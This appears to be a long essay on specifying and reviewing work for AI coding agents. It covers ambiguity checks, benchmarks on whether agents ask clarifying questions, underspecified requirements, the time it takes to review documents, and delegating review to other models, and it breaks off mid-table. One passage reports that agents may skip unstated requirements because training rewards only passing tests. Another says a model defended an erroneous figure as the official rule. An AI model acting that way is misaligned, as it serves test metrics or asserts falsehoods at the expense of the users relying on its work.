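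Once all the requirements are in logical form, the solver can also search for contradictions and redundancy. It found no contradictions but marked two requirements as redundant. One applied when blood pressure in the machine fell below a limit. Another requirement said the pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so in the solver's model the fall could never happen. In a hospital the pressure can still fall, because requiring it to stay high doesn't ensure that it will. An approver who deleted the requirement as redundant might remove the response to a real emergency. Hall and Eiers rightly treat such results as a reason to recheck the requirements, not as a final judgment.

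Kiro's automatic requirements analysis, which Amazon launched in May 2026 according to SiliconANGLE (2026), uses the same approach in three stages.

1. A language model rewrites vague criteria and adds missing ones. The five criteria for deleting a property became eight.
2. The model translates each criterion into logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same.
3. The solver searches the whole set for conflicts and for situations that no rule covers.

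In the second stage, Kiro measures the disagreement with semantic entropy. The usual formula for entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of translations in each group. If ten translations all agree, the entropy is 0. If they split seven to three, it is about 0.88, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3. Kiro accepts the majority translation when entropy is low and discards the translations when it is high, since they are then probably guesses. When entropy is in between, Kiro asks the user to choose, for example, whether "remove the record" means deleting the record or only hiding it.

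The third stage can find conflicts that a careful reader would easily miss. In Amazon's example, one rule requires a shop to fulfil any submitted order if the goods are in stock, and another forbids it to fulfil an order that is cancelled and refunded. Each rule is sensible on its own, but they conflict when a customer resubmits a cancelled order.

The first stage deserves more suspicion. One of the three new criteria prohibits deleting a property that has active leases. This may be a good rule, but it is a business decision that the original text didn't contain, and it looks like a clarification to the approver. Amazon also says the main weakness of the analysis is that it lacks unwritten domain knowledge, so the solver can flag situations that never occur, such as someone cancelling an order before submitting it.

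A check for ambiguity can compare programs instead of logical formulas. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs from the same text and compared how they behaved on tests. On one set of tasks, the share of GPT-4's program pairs that gave different results rose from 14% to 28% when the text was ambiguous. The 14% shows that a difference is not a reliable sign of ambiguity, because programs can also differ when one of them has a bug. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, turns such differences into questions for the user.

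All these methods detect only disagreement between a model's attempts. If every translation of criterion 2 starts timing at the request, the entropy is zero and no question appears, even if the person who wrote the criterion meant timing to start at delivery.

### Do coding agents ask?

An agent could make up for an ambiguous specification by asking about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each one, removing important details. A second copy of GPT-4o, with access to the full text, played the user. The agents received either the full or the shortened version, and their instructions encouraged questions to different degrees.

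| Model | Asked needlessly, neutral instructions | Failed to ask, neutral instructions | Asked needlessly, strong encouragement | Failed to ask, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
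| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. When required to ask questions, it reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text, so the answers were useful. The shortened texts were vaguer than most real ones, which should have made the gaps easier to notice.

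Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, used newer models and subtler gaps. They hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, by omission, ambiguity or contradiction. Half the tasks were changes to existing software and half were database queries. On the software tasks, the share of gaps that agents asked about was 27% for GPT-5.4, 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success rates fell sharply, with GPT-5.4's dropping from 67.3% with full information to 1.3%. Task selection caused part of the drop, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solve without the missing facts. The share of gaps that agents asked about is therefore better evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

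In a side experiment on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. The rate fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the description. Like the model with only the description, a person who approves a specification without looking at the existing system may miss gaps.

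The most recent test is closer to commissioning new software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. They instructed the agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% when it asked them, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, completing 67%.

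So asking questions helps a great deal, even though the agents stopped too early. In typical conversations, they obtained the full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, although they could ask any number of questions. Even after the client fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases.

When Li and colleagues let two of the models ask questions while coding, Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where many gaps came to light only during the work. But the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the project files before asking, so both results fit a process of exploring first, then asking, then building. In Ambig-SWE, which also fits this process, Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked about four questions per task, while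 Qwen asked six and got only slightly more information.

### How many questions are too many?

Femmer and colleagues found that dismissing a false warning often takes only a few seconds, which makes a precision of 59% tolerable. They also report an objection from Daniel Berry and others, who argue that a tool needs a recall close to 100%, because otherwise reviewers either read the whole document anyway or stop looking for that kind of fault and miss what the tool missed. Femmer and colleagues reply that people use spell checkers every day even though they miss many errors. But missed spelling errors do little harm, whereas an ambiguous temperature limit for a dialysis machine could injure a patient, so the demand for near-perfect recall is much more reasonable there.

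An agent's questions take more work to handle than warnings about a word, because someone has to understand the situation and decide. HiL-Bench penalises unnecessary questions by combining question precision (P) with the share of gaps covered (R) in a single score, 2PR/(P + R). An agent that covers 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. This score treats a wasted question and a missed gap as equally serious, which can't be right for every project. For the password-reset email, a wrong guess about delivery time means that some users have to request a second link. A wrong guess about unconfirmed addresses could send a link to a stranger if a user mistyped their own address, so it is worth accepting some wasted questions to have that one asked.

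All three experiments used a language model in place of the user, so they cannot show when people stop answering carefully. To limit the burden on users, Kiro lets them dismiss a question if the ambiguity is intentional and skip the analysis for small specifications, according to its *Analyze Requirements*. A language model also filters out scenarios that seem unsurprising, which saves time but may hide one that would have surprised the approver. Users can also let a language model choose the answers. The updated requirement will then appear to reflect a person's decision about when the 30 minutes begin, even though nobody made one.

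## Which decisions does a specification leave to the agent?

Suppose the developer fixes the wording of the password-reset criteria so that the 30 minutes start when the server accepts the request, and a registered address is one the user has confirmed. Every sentence now has a single reading, but the agent still has a lot to decide. For example, none of the three criteria covers what happens to the first link when a user asks for a second one. A specification with such gaps is underspecified, meaning that several materially different programs would satisfy it.

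### Approving a set of programs

A program either satisfies a specification S or it doesn't, so S picks out a set:

Sat(S) = {P : P satisfies S}

The approver accepts every program that would satisfy the specification, and the agent then delivers one of them. Four questions about the reset email illustrate how much choice this leaves the agent.

| Open question | Reason for yes | Reason for no |
|---|---|---|
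| Do older links stay valid after a new request? | A user who clicks the first of two emails still gets in. | Fewer working links sit in the mailbox. |
| Does the page reveal whether an address has an account? | A user who mistyped the address finds out at once. | Strangers can't use the page to learn who has an account. |
| Does a reset end the user's other sessions? | An intruder who is already logged in loses access. | The user stays logged in on their phone. |
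| Does the database store the token in readable form? | The code is simpler. | Someone who copies the database can't use the links. |

Any combination of answers is possible, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the feature meet all three criteria. In general, k independent two-way choices allow 2^k behaviours. If it is also open whether a link works more than once, there are 32, and with ten such questions there are 1,024. (Each behaviour also corresponds to any number of programs that differ only in matters like variable names.)

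Getting from 16 versions to one takes only four sentences, because each sentence settles one question and halves the number of versions left. Knowing which four questions to ask is harder than writing the sentences.

Some answers may already be in another document. The design for the reset email has the server store a scrambled copy of the token, which settles one of the open decisions, so a developer who confirmed both documents accepted eight versions instead of 16. The same design tells the server to reject links more than 30 minutes old and mentions no other check. An agent that follows it literally will probably keep earlier links valid until they expire, although nobody decided this.

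Specification writers can leave a choice open deliberately. *Specification and Transformation* (Feather, 1984) describes Gist, a specification language meant to allow instructions such as "send this message by any route which will deliver it". A skilled person would choose the route later with a computer's help, and Feather's group insisted that this person keep the initiative. A coding agent, by contrast, usually makes the choice itself. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". The researchers add that once the code exists, it is difficult to tell whose assumptions it contains.

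An omission does no harm if the writer and the reader would fill it in the same way. *TestJack* (2026), which audits tests for coding agents, distinguishes harmless omissions from underspecified requests by whether the writer and reader share the same background. A security engineer may not write that tokens should be scrambled, because every colleague would do it anyway, but the engineer has to find out whether the agent would too.

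### Which open decisions matter?

Nobody can approve every choice in a program, and most choices don't need approval. Sorting them by what could go wrong helps identify which ones need it.

| Consequence | Open decision for the reset email | Should the approver see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Does a reset end other sessions? | Yes |
| Data loss | Does ending a session discard a half-written message? | Yes, since the user can't get the text back |
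| Cost | How many emails can one visitor trigger in an hour? | Yes, if the site pays for each email |
| Compatibility | Does the link open in the existing mobile app? | Yes, if people use the app |
| Style | What is the database table called? | Rarely |

All four questions in the earlier table concern security, although someone who thinks of the feature as a convenience for forgetful users could easily miss that. It also matters whether people would notice a bad choice without checking for it. Somebody will complain about an ugly button colour on the first day, but tokens stored in readable form cause no trouble until someone copies the database.

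In code, a compliance decision can look like a matter of style. Dillon and Varanasi (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, asked an agent to build a feature that lets administrators delete many items at once and logs the action. The sample project had two similar logging functions. The agent used the one that doesn't record how many rows an action affected, so its log entries didn't match the format of the compliance report. Dillon and Varanasi gave the choice of function three points, their highest weight, which they reserved for compliance and security, compared with one point for a style convention.

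### What agents do with the gaps

An agent may fill the same gap differently each time. The code Böckeler got from Tessl varied, though its behaviour did not necessarily vary. But *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 829 programming problems in which repeated requests produced considerably different outputs. The variation remained when the researchers set the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, to zero.

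Grynets and colleagues also passed specifications from one agent to another to convert database scripts. When Gemini worked directly from a specification made with Kiro, only 2.33% of the output was valid database code, and a second run was similarly poor. This is weaker evidence about gaps than it seems, because invalid code isn't one of the programs a specification allows. Gemini was failing to use the specification, not choosing among the programs it permitted. Still, an approver who has seen a specification work well with one agent shouldn't assume it will work with another.

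Gaps can be harder to see when the specification is an existing program. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code move 12 features of a system for managing shopping malls from Visual Basic 6 to C#. One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, listed 331 rules and database operations in its code. The agent failed to carry over 100 of these, leaving out 94 and implementing six badly.

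Many of the missing rules were implicit. For example, the old program hid invalid brands from a list, but the filter was in the code for a form rather than with the other rules about brands. A more serious omission involved purchase requests that needed approval. The old program could email the people responsible and keep the request pending until they acted, but the new program saved the request as open and notified nobody.

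The agent had all the old code, including these rules, so strictly speaking "do what the old program does" leaves nothing open. The claim that agents favour explicit rules also rests on examples, since Alves and colleagues didn't count how many rules of each kind the agent missed. Even so, someone who accepts "works like the current system" as a requirement is approving rules that they and the agent may both have missed.

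Other decisions cannot be found in the code at all. Dillon and Varanasi work for Brief, which sells a system that gives agents access to a team's recorded product decisions. They tested that system on eight tasks in a sample web application. Claude Code scored 19 of 41 points for following the team's decisions when it had only the code, and 39 with Brief. Two of the decisions did not appear in the code, including a convention of putting new features behind a switch, and the agent followed both only when it had Brief.

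This probably overstates the benefit of the product. Dillon and Varanasi designed the tasks to produce a gap, and each of the two invisible decisions came up in only one task, which they ran three times. The version with Brief also wrote a spec with acceptance criteria, could ask for guidance during the work, and had 30 minutes per task instead of five. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the added information and the more structured process. Still, it isn't surprising that an agent misses a convention it has no way to discover.

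Their abstract reports a perfect score for the agent on visible decisions, but the detailed results don't support it. Of the eight decisions marked as visible in the code, the agent without Brief always followed five, followed one in half the tasks that tested it, and never followed the other two. So a team can't rely on an agent to pick up a convention just because the project contains examples of it. *TestJack* suggests one possible reason is that agents recognise an unstated requirement but skip it, because training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover.

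### Can a specification leave out the "how"?

In practice, people find it hard to separate what the software does, which the approver would settle, from how it does it, which would be left to the agent. Spec Kit's instructions are to make this separation by describing a feature without mentioning technology. Böckeler was often unsure when to stay with functions and when to add technical detail, and doubts that the profession has ever been good at separating them.

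*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two arguments against finishing the specification before implementation starts. First, the available technology can force a change to the specification. If the website's mail queue sends messages only once an hour, and requests arrive evenly, about half of all reset links will expire before the email leaves the server, so the team has to change either the 30-minute limit or the queue. Second, an implementation choice can suggest something worth adding. If the login software already records the device used for each session, the team may decide to let users choose which sessions to end.

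*Weaving together requirements and architecture* (Nuseibeh, 2001) accepts that requirements and architecture influence each other and proposes developing both at the same time, in increasing detail. Its model, Twin Peaks, still describes the problem separately from the solution. This seems the right response to Swartout and Balzer, whose arguments are about the order of work and don't show that requirements and design have to be in the same document. Their arguments do mean that someone who approves requirements before a design exists should expect to approve some of them again.

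The client conversations behind SWE-Clar also support this. Li and colleagues measured when clients revealed requirements missing from their first request. On average, 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came up later. The timestamps don't show whether coding had begun, so some of the later requirements may still have arrived in time for the design.

Approvers also care about some decisions about the "how". Users of the website can't see how the database stores a reset token, so by Jackson and Zave's definition this decision belongs in the design. But it serves a requirement that someone who copies the database must not be able to use the reset links. Stating that requirement in the spec lets the agent choose a method and gives later readers the reason for it. However, the approver then has to judge whether the agent's method is good enough, and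 a security specialist may prefer to name the method in the spec.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate, from 1,000 documents they labelled by purpose, that 77.6% of specs contain implementation detail and that in 58.2% it fills at least a section. Of the specs with such detail, 75% name things like classes, file paths or library versions. Yet the guidance for users of both OpenSpec and Spec Kit, which account for most of the files, is to leave this material out.

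Agarwal and colleagues offer three explanations. People add detail where they don't trust the agent or where it lacks information, such as how a company's internal interfaces work. They also keep working out what they want as the work proceeds, as Swartout and Balzer would expect. Finally, the tool's template affects where people put the detail. The first explanation suggests that some of this detail will disappear as models improve, but even a better model can't infer the conventions of a private system.

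The 77.6% figure also doesn't measure how much these specs leave open, because a spec can name every class the agent should create and still not settle whether a reset ends other sessions.

### The price of settling more

Each sentence that fills a gap in the specification gives the approver more to review, and an approver who faces forty of them may skim the one about sessions. Some sentences also go out of date sooner than others. If a developer renames the function revokeAllSessions, an instruction to call it by that name becomes wrong even though the software behaves as before, while "a reset ends all other sessions" remains correct. None of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed mentioned this problem.

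Outdated detail can do harm because agents tend to follow it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites an experiment with 320 runs of Claude Code and Codex CLI. Without an instruction to correct for it, the agents followed a stale instruction file over the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. The experiment tested general instruction files, not specs, but there is no obvious reason agents would be less likely to follow an old spec.

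Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping intended behaviour in the lasting spec and marking implementation sections as applying only to the current change. This limits how long an outdated function name can mislead readers, though it doesn't shorten the review.

In model-driven development, the older practice of generating code from diagrams or special-purpose languages, the generator made many of the decisions that a description left open. A description of an input screen could omit how to check a date because the generator checked dates the same way on every screen. The team could review that method once. A coding agent may decide how to check dates separately for each screen, and the team then has to review each decision.

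Agents remove much of the overhead that limited this practice, but Böckeler worries that projects that treat the spec as the source could be as inflexible as the old approach and as unpredictable as language models. An approver would then have to write and review a lot of detail without getting the same program each time.

### Defaults, assumptions and reasons

A team can recover part of what the generator provided by writing down its defaults. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes the spec for a feature from a system specification that covers the whole project, often in rule files that agents load at the start of every session. The rule "changing a password ends all other sessions" would cover the reset email and any later feature that changes passwords. The paper argues that without such rules, agents produce code that works but doesn't fit the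 architecture. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The team also has to keep its defaults current, because agents readily follow stale files, and whoever approves a feature has to know which defaults apply.

For choices that no default covers, the agent can list its assumptions before it starts. An entry might read:

> Not specified: whether a reset ends other sessions. Assumed: it ends all of them. Reason: someone else may know the old password.

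An approver can accept or reject a listed assumption in a few seconds, and it is then clear who made the decision. Abdo and Brom's workflow adds a formal decision record that includes the rejected alternatives and an event that should prompt a review. But an agent can list only the assumptions it notices. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, tries to uncover more. Its specification agent reads the relevant code, asks the developer about unresolved choices, and returns to the code with each answer, which may expose further gaps.

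Comparing programs written from the same spec helps to find omissions as well as ambiguous wording. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing versions written by two engineers or two independent models. If one version of the reset page reveals whether an account exists and the other doesn't, the spec has a gap. The paper's comparison covers only visible behaviour, so it would miss the readable token.

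The same paper suggests treating behaviour that the spec doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. That is reasonable when the approver has thought about the question and doesn't mind how the agent answers it, but an approver who never thought about sessions didn't intend to leave them undefined. A short list headed "left to the agent" would separate the two cases, since nobody has considered a question that is missing from both the spec and the list.

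Giving the reason for a request may take even less effort. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 badly underspecified software issues and found that 33% lacked a description of the expected behaviour. *RealSWE* (2026) advises users to state the desired behaviour when requesting a bug fix and the motivation when requesting a new feature, although its experiments didn't include the strongest models. For the reset email, the motivation might be that people whose password has been stolen need a way to shut the thief out. An agent that acts on this motivation should end the other sessions and cancel older links without a separate instruction for each. The motivation doesn't indicate whether the page may reveal that an account exists, so the spec still needs a line about that.

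## How much text must be reviewed, and who reads it?

Settling more decisions in writing makes a specification longer, and agents already tend to write long ones. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story covered handling category formats that nobody had introduced yet. Böckeler gave Spec Kit a bigger task, a window summarising data from an existing dashboard. It wrote eight files, which repeated each other and the code already in the project. Böckeler never finished the feature, and thought plain AI-assisted coding could have delivered it in the time spent running Spec Kit and reviewing the results.

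In *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), Colin Eberhardt of the software consultancy Scott Logic recorded how much text there was to review. Eberhardt removed a feature from a hobby app for go-kart racing and rebuilt it with Spec Kit in two steps. The last column shows Eberhardt's usual method of giving the agent short prompts and checking each result.

| | Spec Kit, step 1: manage race tracks | Spec Kit, step 2: use the phone's location | Short prompts, whole feature |
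|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,577 lines | 2,262 lines | None |
| Code | 689 lines | About 300 lines | 1,000 lines |
| Human review | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours | 24 minutes, including testing and small fixes |

The comparison is biased toward the short prompts because Eberhardt had built this feature before, so writing a spec could clarify very little, and because a mistake in a hobby app does almost no harm. But neither fact affects the length of the documents.

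Most of the text came from the planning command. In step 1 it wrote 2,067 lines, which took two hours to review, and Eberhardt wasn't sure anyone was supposed to read them. The spec had only 189 lines. An approver who only wants to know what the software will do could read just the spec, although the agent also builds from the other text.

Step 2 needed less than half as much code as step 1, but its documents were only 12% shorter. Splitting the work into smaller pieces may therefore increase the total reading, unless the tool writes less for smaller pieces.

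### Estimating the reading time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies and estimates the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, according to Education Progress.

Reviewing a spec is slower than reading it, because the reviewer must also judge whether each statement is right and what is missing. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* proposes a limit of 1,500 words or 15 minutes per spec, or 100 words per minute. Eberhardt's pace was similar. Step 1 took about three hours for 2,577 lines, excluding half an hour of code review. That is about 14 lines per minute, or 70 to 140 words per minute if a line averages five to ten words.

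The estimates below use 238 words per minute for reading and 100 for reviewing. The first four lengths are medians that Agarwal and colleagues found in public repositories. The last is the length of Attractor, a project that the company StrongDM publishes only as a specification.

| Document | Words | Reading | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec, spec for an open change | 334 | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
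| OpenSpec, capability spec | 527 | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Kiro, requirements | 877 | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Spec Kit, spec | 1,286 | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Attractor | 34,900 | 2.4 hours | 5.8 hours |

A typical spec is therefore manageable on its own, but the first four rows leave out the design and task files. In Eberhardt's step 1, the spec made up about 8% of the text, not counting the project-wide principles that Spec Kit writes once. If the median Spec Kit spec came with other documents in the same proportion, the whole set would have about 16,000 words and take over an hour to read, or more than two and a half hours to review. The 8% comes from one feature of one app, so the typical share could be very different.

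The existing specs matter too, since a new change may conflict with any of them. Excluding OpenSpec's change records, the median repository in the sample has 19 specs, with a median length of 673 words. Reviewing 19 specs of that length would take about two hours.

### Why agents write so much

Templates are one reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that the headings in spec files largely match those the tool supplies, and half of Spec Kit's specs still contain the word "(mandatory)" from its template. An agent will probably write something under a mandatory heading even if the heading isn't relevant to the feature.

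Agents also invent context. In one of Eberhardt's documents, the agent justified a rule about mobile screens by saying that people at a race track often wear gloves. Eberhardt called this kind of background fake. It sounds reasonable, so the approver has to stop and consider whether it is true and whether it matters, which makes reviewing it tedious.

Other passages repeat what the project already contains. A 406-line research document explained why the new pages should use a library of buttons and forms that every other page in the app already used. Another file used 444 lines to describe a module about a quarter that length.

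Some of the additions were useful, however. The spec listed an assumption that existing records would have to be converted to the new format, which Eberhardt found insightful. An approver who skips everything that looks like padding could miss such an assumption.

### Making the review shorter

Judging by the lengths of OpenSpec's change specs, showing reviewers only what has changed reduces how much they must read, but they can then miss a conflict with an older rule. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show revised acceptance criteria as differences from the previous version and put intended behaviour before implementation detail.

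Dexter Horthy, whose company HumanLayer makes software for working with coding agents, puts the important decisions in a separate document called a "design discussion". Heavybit's *What's Missing to Make AI Agents Mainstream?* describes it as about 200 lines covering the current state of the code, the desired state, the patterns the agent found, the decisions already made and the questions still open. The next document is a two-page outline of the work. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy advises spending ten minutes getting to an 80% chance that a document is right, then moving on to a more detailed one, rather than perfecting each.

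For small additions to existing software, a single file may be enough. Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026) describes a researcher's usual workflow. The researcher drafts one issue description with an agent, a command checks it for completeness and consistency with the project's principles, and the agent builds from it. For a bug like Böckeler's, even this file may be unnecessary if a wrong fix would do little harm.

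### Would it be easier to review the code?

People who build these tools often argue that reading a spec replaces the harder task of reviewing code. Some of the tool makers interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said a concise spec reduced their mental load because they no longer had to review the code, which one of them found "cognitively expensive". Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, similarly argues in SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026) that specs can guide the tests as well as the code, so developers can reason about the software without checking every line.

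Reviewing generated code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it, according to a practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026). Some changes may also be too large for anyone to review properly. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change that affected 189 files. The developer relied on repeated checks of the spec against the existing code, which continued until they found nothing new. Nobody reviewed the resulting code by hand.

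Several tool users told Agarwal and colleagues the opposite, that specs added to their mental load because long agent-written documents were hard to read. Böckeler would "rather review code than all these markdown files". Eberhardt's figures support this preference, since in step 1 he reviewed code at 23 lines per minute and documents at 14.

Horthy and HumanLayer used to tell engineers to read the agent's plan instead of its code, expecting that they could review 200 lines of plan rather than 2,000 lines of code. In practice, a 1,000-line plan produced about 1,000 lines of code, which sometimes differed from the plan. After six months the team had to replace large parts of its own system, and Horthy now tells people to read the code. A spec, like a plan, saves reading only if it is much shorter than the code people would otherwise review. Eberhardt had almost four lines of documents for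 every line of code in step 1, and more than seven in step 2.

The two sides are partly talking about specs of different sizes. On a Thoughtworks podcast, Böckeler said that a "spec" can be anything from a longer prompt to 50 Markdown files. A short spec could easily be quicker to review than code, even though 50 files are not.

It also matters who wrote the spec. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) says code takes "a lot less effort to review" when it started from the developer's own specification. That developer had already decided what to build and knew what to look for. But agents drafted the specs for nearly all the participants interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues, and for most of the student projects examined in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026). Someone who approves an agent's draft after a quick read hasn't done the thinking that made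 the code easier to review.

### Who reads the specs?

Agarwal and colleagues asked their 21 participants how they reviewed specs.

| | Read in full | Read in part | Left the review mainly to agents | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool users (13) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Tool makers (8) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The people who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people shared the review. In one, colleagues each took a section, and in another a technical lead had to approve the spec. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that sharing the review may explain who reads everything as much as whether someone makes tools or uses them.

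Approval gates did not ensure that participants read the specs in full. Only three of the seven who approved every phase did so, along with three of the ten who approved only the spec. The later checks that those ten relied on usually start from the same spec, so they may not catch problems that a quick reading missed.

Public repositories show few signs that a second person reads the specs. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% have a single author. The 81.5% of spec files with only one recorded commit inflate this figure, because a single commit normally has one author. Among the files with several commits, about 91% still have one author. Comments are also scarce. Agarwal and colleagues found 1,731 comments attached to lines of a spec, and 68.5% came from bots. There were none in 210 of the 266 repositories, and people started only 112 comment threads.

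These traces can't show how closely anyone read. A developer who studies an agent's draft for an hour and accepts it unchanged leaves the same record as one who never opens it. Teams may discuss a spec in meetings that leave no trace, and many open-source projects have only one developer. A bot can also post ten comments where a person would post one, so the bots' 68.5% share of comments may overstate their share of reviews. The histories also have gaps because they don't follow a file to a new location, and OpenSpec moves every completed change to an archive.

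### Leaving the review to another agent

Delegating the review makes sense for some kinds of error and fails almost completely for others. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) tested this with 47 public design documents. The title refers to a Google workflow in which one agent session, the elephant, develops a design in a long conversation with a person. Fresh sessions, the goldfish, then review the design without seeing that conversation.

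Farrag used agents to plant nine defects in each document and write a conversation in which a developer had agreed on the correct design. Two reviewers using the same model received the document, but only one also received the conversation.

| Planted defect | Example | Found from the document alone | Found with the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing decision | The design leaves out an agreement to turn off disk writes during tests. | 62.4% | 94.8% |
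| Conflict with the agreement | Chat commands expire after five minutes instead of the agreed 60 seconds. | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Error visible in the document | The text mentions ten events, but the list has twelve. | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2% results from the study's design, because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. It still illustrates the problem, since a five-minute limit looks sensible and only someone who knows about the 60 seconds can object to it.

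Giving the reviewer the conversation fixes this if the conversation contains the agreement. Farrag's scripts stated each agreement clearly, but people in real conversations change their minds or leave out things they consider obvious. The detection rates may also be optimistic, because on 11 documents that each contained a real error developers had later corrected, each reviewer found only three to five of the errors.

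Delegating the review doesn't spare people the reading, either. The document-only reviewer reported an average of 23 findings per document, of which about 18 matched no planted defect. Some of those may be real problems, but a person has to decide which. Google's five-stage review took five times as long, produced nearly as many findings and detected fewer of the planted defects.

It may help to have a different model review the material than the one that wrote it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of them, while one such review plus one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. This pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the other company's model, so that model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it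 was different from the writer.

Different models can also share a gap in their knowledge. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, swapped the required fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft in code. Claude and Codex missed the error in all five runs, and Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule. Gemini caught it every time, but all four models tested missed a violation of a medical coding rule. Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules, so the results don't show how common such failures are. Claude and Codex would probably miss the same fuel error in a spec, though, while a pilot might notice it immediately.

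The risk grows when one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests. Suppose it misunderstands the 60-second limit and writes "five minutes" in the spec. It then builds a five-minute limit and a test that expects one, and the test passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, and points out that a separate agent for the tests helps only if it doesn't inherit the misunderstanding. An agent that works from the approved spec will inherit it, even if it is independent of the builder.

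Agarwal and colleagues argue that delegating spec review removes the one point where a person decides what the system should do. This is slightly too strong, because someone who tries the finished software may notice that commands last too long. But by then the agent has built the wrong thing, and the person could miss a less visible mistake. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* uses a second model more cautiously, giving it the spec for tricky features but still making the decisions and copying back only the suggestions that seem useful.

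An approver with little time should probably read the acceptance criteria first. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 participants. Of the 11 who defined or checked acceptance criteria or tests themselves, two described verification as difficult or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The numbers are small, and criteria may be easier to write for software that is easy to check. Still, a criterion such as "commands expire after five minutes" takes a couple of seconds to read, and the person who asked for 60 seconds has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

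## Can anyone judge a specification before working software exists?

Someone who asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds can reject a specification that says "five minutes" because they already know what they want. For many requirements, nobody knows yet. Lahiri points out that the user is a specification's only oracle, meaning the only source of the right answer. Tests can check code against a specification, but somebody has to compare the specification itself with an intention that exists only in the user's head.

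People often have an incomplete idea of what they want from software. Barry Boehm called this IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it". People who can't describe a good screen for a task may still reject a bad one after using it for a minute.

Some practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that reading a coding agent's draft showed them what they hadn't decided. But they were still working out what they wanted while the agent built the software, and some who began with only a vague idea made a prototype first. Participants also found it hard to judge whether a spec was correct. These recollections don't show how much a careful reader could have caught. Researchers measured that in the 1990s, with specifications written for human programmers.

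### How many faults do careful readers find?

In a software inspection, several people read a document separately, list its faults and then usually meet to merge their lists. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested three ways of reading with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The teams inspected a 24-page specification for a water-level monitor and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control, with two hours for the reading. Some teams had only a list of fault types. Others had a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each reader followed a detailed procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

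Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and reported the results in a later paper with the same main title, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found.

| Reading method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
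|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of fault types only | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
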